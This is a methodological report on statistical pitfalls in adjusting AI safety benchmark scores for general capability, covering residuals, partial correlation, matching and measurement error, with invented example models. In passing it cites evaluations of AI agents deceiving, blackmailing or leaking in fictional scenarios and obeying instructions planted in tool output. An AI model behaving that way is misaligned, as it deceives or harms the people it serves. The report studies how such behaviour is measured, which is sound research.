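# Statistical pitfalls of adjusting AI safety scores for capability

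## What a capability-adjusted safety score is

A capability-adjusted safety score is a language model's score on a safety test, statistically corrected for the model's general ability. The test might measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or how often it ignores malicious instructions planted in a web page it reads. General ability is roughly what benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding measure. Safety scores and general ability often rise together across models, so a ranking by safety can largely be a ranking by size and training effort. Researchers adjust the scores to see what differences remain after removing this shared variation. In this report, a higher safety score means a safer model unless the text says otherwise.

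A more capable model may look safer because it recognizes that a request is harmful, or that a file contains an instruction its user never gave. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, found that models with stronger instruction-following generally had higher safety rates among runs that ended in a clear safe or unsafe verdict. Weak models can also fail for reasons unrelated to any inclination to cause harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them harmful prompts. Some models replied with a single character, and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for judging responses, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

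Capability can also make a model look less safe, because harmful tasks take skill to complete. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of each task an agent completes. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that this counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. An agent that tries and fails can score the same as one that refuses, although their propensities (how readily each attempts the behavior) are quite different.

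The direction of the correlation also varies between tests. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, stronger models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks when the set-up encouraged deception, but tended weakly to deceive more in coding. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of models. The correlation may also depend on which models are included. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues' capability measure had a correlation of −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model has an incentive to blackmail or leak. Across an expanded set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty range for the change included zero.

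### Terms

*True capability*, written θ, is the ability one wants to adjust for, and nobody observes it directly. Researchers have a *capability score*, written C: a benchmark result, say, or a *capability composite* that combines several benchmarks. The simplest model of measurement treats the score as true capability plus random error, C = θ + e, with the error unrelated to θ. The *reliability* of the score is then

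$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

the share of its variance across models that comes from true differences. If true differences contribute a variance of 80 and error contributes 20, λ is 0.8. Error enters through the choice of questions, the format of the prompt, or the luck of a single run, and any λ below 1 biases the adjustments described below.

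A common way to estimate reliability is internal consistency, the degree to which the parts of a test agree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports a very high value of 0.978 for 37 alignment behaviors across 24 models. That value is for the safety measure and doesn't show whether a capability score used alongside it is reliable.

The *reference panel* is the set of models used to estimate the adjustment. The panel in the table below has six invented models. The third column shows the safety score under study, S, and the fourth shows the score on a second safety test, J. J could measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The developers of Ash and Cedar gave their models extra refusal training.

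| Model | Capability score C | Safety score S | Second test J | Extra training | Predicted S | Residual of S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Ash | 40 | 56 | 38 | yes | 50 | +6 |
| Birch | 40 | 46 | 32 | no | 50 | −4 |
| Cedar | 60 | 63 | 45 | yes | 60 | +3 |
| Elm | 60 | 53 | 55 | no | 60 | −7 |
| Fir | 80 | 75 | 69 | no | 70 | +5 |
| Larch | 80 | 67 | 61 | no | 70 | −3 |

### Regress and subtract

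Fit a straight line that predicts safety from capability, S = a + bC, by least squares. The slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (C-\bar C)(S-\bar S)}{\sum (C-\bar C)^2} = \frac{800}{1600} = 0.5.$$

Both averages are 60, so the intercept is 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 30. Each model's predicted safety score is 30 + 0.5C. The *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one:

$$R = S - (a + bC).$$

Ash scores 56 where the line predicts 50, so its residual is +6. Ash moves from fourth on raw safety to first on residuals, while Larch drops from second to fourth. But Ash still scores 19 points below Fir on the actual test. Residuals also sum to zero across the models used to fit the line, so some models would land above it even if all six were dangerous.

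Researchers on image classifiers used the same arithmetic earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to know which classifiers cope well with a changed set of photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test set confounded the comparison, since better classifiers did better on both sets. They defined *effective robustness* as

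$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary set, acc₂ its accuracy on the changed one, and β the accuracy one would expect on the changed set given acc₁. They estimated β only on standard models, with no special robustness training, so that a positive value would mean more robustness than standard models of the same accuracy achieve. The line therefore belongs to the panel: *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for models trained on two different image collections.

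Taori and colleagues also warned that a good residual alone does not make a training method useful, because the method can raise a model's residual while lowering both accuracies. The same warning applies to safety. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points, but the ResNet50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ResNet50 models without adversarial training.

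### Partial correlation

Suppose a researcher notices that the two safety tests in the table correlate at 0.83 and suspects that they measure a common safe disposition. Both also rise with capability, which might be the whole explanation. A *partial correlation* checks this by removing from each test the part that capability linearly predicts:

1. Regress S on C and keep the residuals: +6, −4, +3, −7, +5, −3.
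2. Regress J on C, which gives the line 5 + 0.75C, and keep those residuals: +3, −3, −5, +5, +4, −4.
3. Correlate the two lists.

The result is 0.10. One can reach it without computing any residuals, from the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{SJ\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SJ}-r_{SC}\,r_{JC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{JC}^2)}} = \frac{0.830-0.857\times 0.949}{\sqrt{(1-0.857^2)(1-0.949^2)}}\approx 0.10.$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation the two tests would show if capability were all they had in common. Here it is 0.81, so subtracting it from the observed correlation leaves almost nothing.

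Many studies use ranks instead of raw scores. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it captures any steadily rising relation, straight or curved. Wang and colleagues convert capability and the two variables of interest to ranks, regress each variable's ranks on capability rank, and take the Spearman correlation of the residuals. Their capability score is the average of standardized results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After this adjustment, AgentHarm safety still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. They interpret this result cautiously because both tests measure harmful compliance and because resampling the developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

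Adjusting for capability with a line, a curve or ranks can give quite different results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined whether a compression-based measure on pairs of models predicts that the two fail together. Its outcome is not a safety score, but the arithmetic is the same. The partial correlation was −0.026 with a linear control, −0.110 with a quadratic control and −0.143 with ranks.

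### Matching

*Matching* means comparing only models, or groups of models, with about the same capability score. In the table, Ash and Cedar, which received the extra refusal training, average 59.5 on safety, and the four other models average 60.25, so the training looks useless or slightly harmful. With matching, Ash scores 10 points higher than Birch at capability 40, and Cedar scores 10 points higher than Elm at capability 60, so the matched difference is +10. Fir and Larch are excluded because no model at capability 80 received the training.

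Real models rarely have exactly equal capability, so researchers group models of similar capability. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what drives model behavior, sorted its models into four capability buckets by how long a task each can complete. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measures capability with "capability-twin" tasks, which test whether an agent is competent at the workflow itself. It reports that similarly competent models can have markedly different safety outcomes.

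### How the procedures are related

All three compare a model's safety with the safety expected at its capability. When two models have the same capability score, the line predicts the same safety score for both, so the gap between their safety scores equals the gap between their residuals. For example, Ash and Birch differ by 56 − 46 = 10 in safety score and by 6 − (−4) = 10 in residual. Partial correlation measures how closely the residuals for two variables vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

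Multiple regression is another method of this kind. It predicts S from capability and the extra training together. The coefficient on training equals the slope you get by regressing both S and the training variable on capability, then regressing the first set of residuals on the second. For the models in the table, it is about 8.3 points, compared with 10 from matching. The regression keeps Fir and Larch, but it assumes that safety rises linearly with capability and that the training adds the same number of points at every level of capability. Matching needs neither assumption to compare the pairs, but it gives no estimate for strong models.

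### *Safetywashing* and the turn to AI safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues introduced the practice to AI safety in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They wanted to know which popular safety benchmarks would improve anyway as models became more capable.

They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, from grade-school arithmetic to medical exam questions, and standardized each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. Then they extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance across 26 chat models and 78.3% across 27 base models, which had not been further trained as assistants. A model's capability score was its value on this component. They then computed the Spearman correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark.

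Among chat models, two measures that developers often cite for alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a language model grades, correlated at 0.787, and Chatbot Arena, a ranking from users' votes, at 0.621. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correlated at 0.812. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at 0.815, and that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

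That cutoff is a convention. With 26 models, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.40 runs from about zero to about 0.7, even if every model counts as an independent observation. The cutoff also applies only to positive correlations, so Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking and harm in text games, as having a low correlation at −0.499. Their correlation for a test of hazardous biological knowledge was −0.875. Capability predicts the ranking on that test as well as it would at +0.875, but in reverse order. A strong negative correlation does rule out easy safetywashing, since more capable models score worse, but it does not show that the test measures something separate from capability.

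In their clearest case, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are, correlated with accuracy at 0.955. Algebra explains this, because the score splits into a calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and success, and a second term that shrinks toward zero as a model becomes highly accurate. A metric built on the calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.201.

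Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and that designers look for benchmarks where this correlation is low. They do not rank models by residuals. They are skeptical of leaving it to a benchmark's users to control for capability, because early research on corrupted images proposed metrics that adjusted for general performance and later work moved away from them.

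### Three questions, with different assumptions

Ren and colleagues ask whether a benchmark measures anything besides capability, and Petrova and Burden asked the same about their own. Across 19 models, their general alignment factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite from the research organization Epoch AI. That correlation corresponds to 52% of the variance (0.72 squared), and they concluded that nearly half remains unexplained. Reading that remainder as something distinct from capability requires assuming that both scores are reliable, that the index covers the abilities the alignment test draws on, and that the relation is linear. Otherwise the remainder also includes noise and abilities the index misses. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small. With 19 independent models, the usual 95% interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.39 to 0.89,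 or roughly 16% to 78% of the variance.

A developer choosing a model wants to know whether it is safer than others of similar capability. A residual or a matched comparison is the natural way to answer this. Neither requires a causal claim, but the expected safety score has to be right at that level of capability, and the panel has to be one with which the comparison makes sense. *DecepEval* made an informal comparison of this kind and found more induced deception in Claude models than in GPT models of similar coding capability. Wang and colleagues found that substantial differences between developers remained after they adjusted safety ranks for capability. They add that exam-style questions may not measure the ability to act as an agent. Two models with equal MMLU scores may differ greatly in how well they use tools, in which case part of the "safety" gap between them is a capability gap.

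The hardest of the three questions to answer is whether a training method made models safer. Ash's 10-point advantage over Birch is the effect of extra refusal training only if the two would have scored the same without it. They might not have, for example if Ash's developer also filtered its data more carefully. Attributing the difference to the training requires assuming that, at equal capability scores, trained and untrained models don't differ systematically in anything else that affects safety, and that the training itself did not change the capability score.

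Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes many of these differences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets, four of them with checkable answers, and compared each result with the unmodified model on both task accuracy and safety. They argue that researchers should tie fine-tuning to a specific capability goal before drawing conclusions about safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for broad misbehavior that results from narrow fine-tuning, flags a possible confound when a fine-tuned model's capability falls more than 5 percentage points below its base model's. It also compares pairs of models trained under similar conditions on different text, so any loss of capability should affect both similarly. The models trained on text meant to induce misalignment shifted more, which suggests that the content of the text contributed to the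 shift, not just lost capability.

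## How random error in the capability score biases the adjustment

Regression, partial correlation and matching all hold the capability score constant, while the aim is to hold true capability constant. When the score contains random error, part of the effect of capability stays in the adjusted safety scores, where it looks like a difference in safety.

### The slope comes out too flat

Suppose that a model's safety depends on its true capability θ and on everything else that makes it safe or unsafe, written U:

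$$S = \alpha + \beta\theta + U, \qquad C = \theta + e.$$

U is the part researchers are after. Assume that θ, U and the error e are unrelated to one another. In a large panel, least squares then gives the slope

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}=\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}=\lambda\beta.$$

The error adds nothing to the numerator of the slope, because it is unrelated to safety, but it increases the denominator by widening the spread of capability scores. The slope is therefore multiplied by the reliability, which shrinks it. Statisticians call this *regression dilution*. Charles Spearman described it in 1904 as attenuation.

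Subtracting the fitted line, with θ now standing for the distance from the panel average, leaves

$$R = \beta(1-\lambda)\theta + U - \lambda\beta e.$$

The term β(1−λ)θ is the part of true capability's effect that the adjustment failed to remove. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of that effect remains in the residual R. Even so, least squares makes the correlation between R and the capability score C exactly zero at any reliability. A researcher who checks the adjustment by plotting residuals against capability scores will therefore find no linear trend, however much of the effect remains.

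For example, four more invented models have a safety of exactly 30 + 0.5θ, so U is zero for all of them. The capability test scores two of them 10 points too high and the other two 10 points too low. True capability has a variance of 400 and the error has a variance of 100, so λ is 0.8.

| Model | True capability θ | Error e | Capability score C | Safety score S | Predicted S | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
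| Hazel | 40 | −10 | 30 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| Maple | 40 | +10 | 50 | 50 | 56 | −6 |
| Oak | 80 | −10 | 70 | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Pine | 80 | +10 | 90 | 70 | 72 | −2 |

The fitted line is 36 + 0.4C, so its slope is 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. No model here is safer or less safe than its true capability implies, so a perfect adjustment would give all four an adjusted score of zero. Instead, the two strong models average +2 and the two weak ones −2, because the adjustment removes only part of capability's effect. The larger gaps within each pair come from luck on the capability test. Maple scored 10 points too high, so the line predicts a higher safety score than its true capability warrants.

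When safety rises with capability, this bias makes strong models look safer for their capability than they are. It makes them look less safe when safety falls with capability, as it did across 21 models in the blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues used.

The diluted slope is still the right one for predicting a new model's safety from its capability score alone. If that score is about as noisy as those in the panel, 0.4 gives the best linear prediction, because a high score is partly good luck and the flatter slope allows for that. But the flatter slope removes only part of the relationship between safety and true capability, so the residual can't be read as safety with capability taken out.

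Error in the safety score has a milder effect. If the measured score is S + f, where f is random error unrelated to anything else, then Cov(S + f, C) equals Cov(S, C), so the expected slope does not change and f is simply added to the residual. Individual residuals become noisier and the slope less certain, but the error does not systematically favor strong or weak models. Adding questions to a safety test therefore makes the residuals more precise without removing the capability left in them.

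### Partial correlations stay too close to the raw correlation

If two safety tests, S and J, each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else, their raw correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Holding true capability constant would reduce this correlation to zero, but researchers can only hold the capability score constant. Each test correlates with that score at 0.8√λ, where λ is the score's reliability, which is less than 1 because of random error.

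The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked out the consequence. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, gave a formula for the partial correlation that allows for an unreliable control. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020) reprint it in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, a simulation study of the same problem. In the notation used here, with ρ for a correlation with true capability, it is

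$$r_{SJ\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SJ}-\lambda\,\rho_{S\theta}\,\rho_{J\theta}}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda\rho_{S\theta}^2)(1-\lambda\rho_{J\theta}^2)}}.$$

For the two tests above this becomes

$$r_{SJ\cdot C}=\frac{0.64\,(1-\lambda)}{1-0.64\,\lambda}.$$

| Reliability λ of the capability score | Correlation of each test with the score | Partial correlation (should be 0) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
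| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

A reliability of 0.8 is respectable by the standards of psychological testing, but adjusting for a capability score that reliable still leaves a partial correlation of 0.26 between two safety tests that are related only through capability. Someone could easily report that correlation as evidence of a safe disposition common to both tests.

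The size of the artifact depends on how strongly both tests correlate with capability. If each correlates at only 0.4 with true capability, a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 produces a spurious partial correlation of just 0.04. Undercorrection cannot explain the correlation of 0.72 that Wang and colleagues found between AgentHarm safety and their jailbreak test, because the jailbreak test correlated at only 0.08 with their capability score, leaving very little shared capability to remove.

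Error in the control can also hide a real association. Suppose J falls with capability while S rises with it. The two tests then correlate negatively only because of capability, and an imperfect control leaves some of that correlation in place. If capability correlates at −0.8 with J and 0.8 with S, the spurious partial correlation at λ = 0.8 is −0.26, which could cancel a true positive association of about that size. Wang and colleagues correctly warn that error in their capability measures can weaken partial correlations, but when both tests move with capability in the same direction, the bias is upward.

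Random error in the capability score may even give the adjusted correlation the wrong sign. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that nobody can safely infer the sign of the partial correlation between true scores from the one between observed scores. In the six-model table in the previous section, S and J had a partial correlation of 0.10 after adjustment for C. If C had a reliability of 0.98, the partial correlation given true capability would be zero, and at a reliability of 0.95 it would be −0.24. Both tests correlate so highly with capability that very little error in C is enough to reverse the sign.

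### False positives grow with the sample

Kahneman applied the warning to matched groups and analysis of covariance as well as to partial correlation. In all three, an unreliable control variable produces what he called "a systematic bias of undercorrection." Five years later, Meehl (1970) endorsed the point in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design* and complained that the literature was full of researchers who had missed it.

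Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often the bias leads to a false finding. Their opening example simulates 120 summer days on which hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which are otherwise unconnected. The analyst controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt instead of the actual temperature. These ratings have a reliability of 0.40, typical for a single questionnaire item. In one simulation, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the ratings reduced the correlation to 0.33, which was still highly significant, while controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Across 10,000 simulations, the analyst found a spurious link between sales and deaths after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

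They then calculated error rates for a general case in which an outcome depends on one trait, and a second trait correlates with the first but has no effect of its own. The researcher measures both traits with error and tests whether the second predicts the outcome after controlling for the first. This test should give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.8 | False positives at reliability 0.4 |
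|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The rate for 120 observations is far below the 92% in the ice cream example, because temperature correlates more strongly with both variables in that example. The table also assumes error in the predictor of interest, which weakens every correlation involving it.

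Undercorrection makes false findings more likely as the sample grows, even though a larger sample usually protects against them. It shifts the estimate away from zero by an amount that doesn't depend on sample size, while the standard error shrinks with more data. For the two safety tests with a spurious partial correlation of 0.26, under the usual approximation for independent observations, a 5% significance test would reject zero about 19% of the time with 20 models, 75% with 100, and practically always with 500.

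Many of the panels in this field have around 20 to 40 models, so the more likely result is a partial correlation of about 0.26 that is not statistically significant, but the estimate is just as wrong. Westfall and Yarkoni give a case with 100 observations, reliabilities of 0.4 and a true partial correlation of 0.01. The average estimate is 0.22, and the middle 95% of estimates run from 0.02 to 0.40, which excludes the true value. Reporting effect sizes instead of significance tests does not solve the problem, and neither does a Bayesian analysis that ignores measurement error.

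In their results, as both predictors become less reliable together, false positives first become more common and then less common, usually peaking at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. When reliability is very low, every correlation is so weak that the test rarely gives a significant result, true or false.

Sorjonen and colleagues varied the reliabilities separately. With 500 simulated subjects, a reliability of 0.4 for the confounder and 0.8 for the predictor and the outcome, the false-positive rate was 78%. The risk rose as the predictor and the outcome became more reliable. In the example of the two safety tests, if the tests also had a reliability of 0.8, their spurious partial correlation would be 0.17 instead of 0.26, because their own noise weakens it. A field that makes its safety benchmarks more reliable but keeps its old capability score can therefore expect more spurious findings.

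The same bias can make one trait look like two. If a safety score and a capability score are both noisy measures of one trait, a regression that includes both will often find that each predicts the outcome, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that they measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni find that the rate of this error exceeds 65% at a sample size of 300 when the scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and the true correlation between the trait and the outcome is 0.5.

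They also show the pattern in real data from about 600 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires with overlapping traits. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of extraversion, which theorists regard as the same trait, each seemed to help predict many of 60 kinds of behavior independently of the other. These separate contributions almost disappeared in a model that allowed for measurement error.

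### How reliable are benchmark scores?

Everything above depends on λ, and its value for a benchmark depends on which sources of error one counts. Error from the choice of questions is the easiest to assess. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves 50 times, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and applied the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full test from that of half a test. The estimated reliability was 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, across about 45 models.

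One can check these values against other numbers in the same study. The typical standard error of a model's score from the choice of questions alone was 1.6 points on MMLU and 3.3 on GPQA. The standard deviation across models was 8.7 points on MMLU and 18.2 on GPQA. This gives MMLU a reliability of 1 − (1.6/8.7)², or about 0.97, and GPQA the same. At a reliability of 0.96 or 0.97, the two safety tests in the example would have a spurious partial correlation of only 0.05 to 0.07. If the choice of questions were the only source of error, most researchers could ignore it.

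These values, however, are for a panel with a wide range of ability. If a panel of strong models all scored near 90% on the same 500 MMLU questions, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and λ would be roughly 1 − (1.3/3)², or 0.8. Reliability is lower on the same exam because the differences between models shrink much more than the error does. A reliability estimated on 45 varied models is therefore a poor guide to an adjustment among the ten best.

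*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this dependence on spread when a language model grades answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its individual verdicts wrong. In simulations that kept this error rate fixed, an internal-consistency coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

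Zhu's study also exposes a second weakness, which is that a coefficient of this kind cannot be used to measure how much error the grader contributes. On the real answers, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. Purely random mistakes at the judge's rate would have lowered it to about 0.47, but this judge's mistakes clustered within particular questions and answers, and clustered mistakes can look like consistency.

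Split halves of a capability benchmark have the same limitation. Both halves use the same prompt, answer format, scoring script and software. If that set-up happens to suit one model and hurt another, it shifts the model's score on both halves together, and the split-half method counts the shift as a true difference. Write V_p for the variance of these model-specific shifts and V_q for the variance from the choice of questions. The split-half method estimates

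$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+V_p}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+V_p+V_q}, \qquad\text{while}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+V_p+V_q}.$$

If true differences account for 80% of the variance in scores, the set-up for 17% and the questions for 3%, the split-half estimate of reliability is 0.97, because both halves share the same set-up. The real reliability is 0.80. Adding questions reduces only the question variance, V_q, so reliability under a single prompt can't exceed 80/97, or about 0.82, however long the exam is.

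The size of V_p for real benchmarks is much less certain. The best indication in Wang and colleagues comes from a change in the source of their MMLU scores. They first used the figures that model providers publish, then tested all the models themselves under one protocol. In an exploratory analysis of 18 models, they extracted the first principal component of three safety scores and two capability scores. MMLU's correlation with this component, called its loading, was 0.42 with the providers' figures and 0.74 under the single protocol.

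If random error alone caused the drop, the providers' figures would be only about a third as reliable as the others, since (0.42/0.74)² is 0.32. This inference is very rough because the sample is small, the component itself changes when the data change, and providers may choose favorable settings, which isn't random error. But a gap of this size is hard to reconcile with treating MMLU scores from different sources as interchangeable at a reliability of 0.96. A capability score assembled from published model cards probably contains more error than the split-half figures suggest. Even under the uniform protocol, each model took each benchmark only once, so the analysis could not measure variation between runs.

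*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reviews further evidence from earlier studies. Small changes to the order of answer choices moved models by up to 8 places on an MMLU leaderboard. In another study, formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. Differences in computing infrastructure gave standard deviations of up to nine points, even with the randomness in word choice switched off. These are extreme cases, and typical effects may be much smaller.

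Prompt wording distorts a capability adjustment when it helps some models and hurts others, because the adjustment depends on differences between models. A wording that lowers every model's score by one point moves the intercept of the line and leaves every residual unchanged. The reshuffled leaderboard is therefore more worrying than a small change in average accuracy. The effect looks milder in Messing's own MMLU data, where average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. The prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated overall mean, but neither figure measures how much the wordings changed the differences between models.

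The choice of grader can affect safety scores far more than the wording of the prompt. Messing analyzed 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, using three language models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources of variance. Conventional confidence intervals also miss the true value more often as the number of items grows, because adding items narrows the intervals without reducing the error from the choice of judge.

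Random grading errors in the safety score make the residuals noisier without biasing the slope. Random errors cause undercorrection when they affect the capability score, which can happen when that score relies on graders, as MT-Bench does, or on votes, as Chatbot Arena does. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change which model ranked first.

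### When the error is not random

The formula b = λβ requires error that has nothing to do with true capability or with the other influences on safety. Without that condition the slope is

$$b=\frac{\beta\,[\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,e)]+\mathrm{Cov}(U,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)},$$

and it can be too flat, too steep or even of the wrong sign. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, a review written mainly for health researchers. Once errors correlate with important factors in the model, they write, "all bets are off": nobody can predict whether the adjustment will reduce the bias or add to it without knowing how the errors arise.

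Contamination is a likely source of such an error, because a model whose training data contained the test questions scores above its true capability. Suppose a model has a true capability of 60 and a safety score of 60, as the line 30 + 0.5C from the first section predicts. If leaked questions raise its capability score to 75, the line predicts a safety score of 67.5, and the model's residual falls from 0 to −7.5. The model now looks less safe than expected for its capability, though its behavior hasn't changed.

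If leaks occurred at random across models, contamination would lower λ and the classical formula would still hold across the panel. A split-half estimate would miss this drop, because leaked questions would probably raise scores on both halves. The formula fails if, for example, developers who are careless about leaked questions are also careless about safety, so that high error goes with low U. If the true slope is 0.5, the variance is 80 for true capability and 20 for error, and the covariance between U and the error is −10, the fitted slope is 0.3, while the formula gives 0.4. A covariance of +20 would make the fitted slope 0.6, which is steeper than the true slope, and the adjustment would remove too much. That could happen if careful attention to the required answer format raised scores on both the capability test and the safety test.

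Faulty questions cause a different kind of error. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, the best possible model scores about 90%, and strong models lose more points than weak ones. As long as the loss is proportional to capability, the predicted safety scores stay the same, because the slope steepens to match the smaller scale. But once several strong models reach that ceiling, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise. The reliability of the scores within that group can then be very low, even if the benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones almost perfectly.

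Error in the safety score can also bias the slope if the error varies with capability. Wang and colleagues found a clear case in InjecAgent, a test of whether agents that use tools obey instructions planted in the tools' output. The share of output that the scorer could use ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability, so weaker models tended to have more unusable runs.

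Some models' scores depend heavily on how those runs are treated. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 31.9% of attacks if invalid output is ignored, 73.7% if it counts as safe, and 12.3% if it counts as a successful attack. OpenAI's o3-mini, whose output was always valid, scored 87.3% under all three rules. Counting invalid output as safe raises the scores of weak models and flattens the relation with capability, while counting it as a successful attack steepens the relation. After adjustment for capability, the correlation between InjecAgent scores and safety in the blackmail scenarios was 0.28, 0.26 or 0.40, depending on the rule. Wang and colleagues judged that no qualitative conclusion changed, which is fair given how uncertain correlations from 21 models are.

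Graders can also introduce systematic error. The judge in Zhu's study accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Equal leniency toward every model would shift only the intercept, but leniency that varied between models would affect more than that, and there is evidence that language models favor text they generated themselves. If two safety tests share a grader, its bias affects both scores and can create a partial correlation even when the capability score has no error. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in Wang and colleagues' study both used OpenAI models as graders. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by a Gemini model, the partial correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so a shared grader probably explains little of the correlation.

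## Comparing groups of models matched on capability

When two groups of models differ in average capability, models from the stronger group still tend to have higher true capability than models from the other group with the same capability score. Matching therefore doesn't avoid the problem caused by a slope that is too flat, even though it requires no fitted line.

### Equal scores, unequal capability

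Suppose family A's models average 60 in capability and family B's average 40, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8 within each family. A researcher compares the models from each family that score 50. This is a low score for family A. Some of A's models score 50 because they are weak for the family and others because they had bad luck on the test, so their true capability is above 50 on average. For family B, 50 is a high score that is partly due to good luck, so the true capability of B's matched models is below 50 on average.

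The best linear prediction of true capability, which psychometricians call Kelley's equation, moves the score part of the way back toward μ, the average of the model's own group:

$$E(\theta\mid C)=\mu+\lambda(C-\mu).$$

This gives 60 + 0.8 × (50 − 60) = 52 for models from family A and 40 + 0.8 × (50 − 40) = 48 for models from family B. Wainer (2000) explains the equation using a test score midway between the averages of two groups, where the best estimate of a person's true score depends on the person's group.

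Now suppose that misbehavior, the percentage of test scenarios in which a model does something harmful, rises by half a point for each point of true capability, and that the families are otherwise identical. The matched models from family A will misbehave 2 points more often than those from family B, although there is no real difference between the families at equal capability. In general, the gap in true capability that remains after matching is

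$$(1-\lambda)(\mu_A-\mu_B),$$

here 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. It is the same at whatever score the researcher matches, and testing more models doesn't shrink it.

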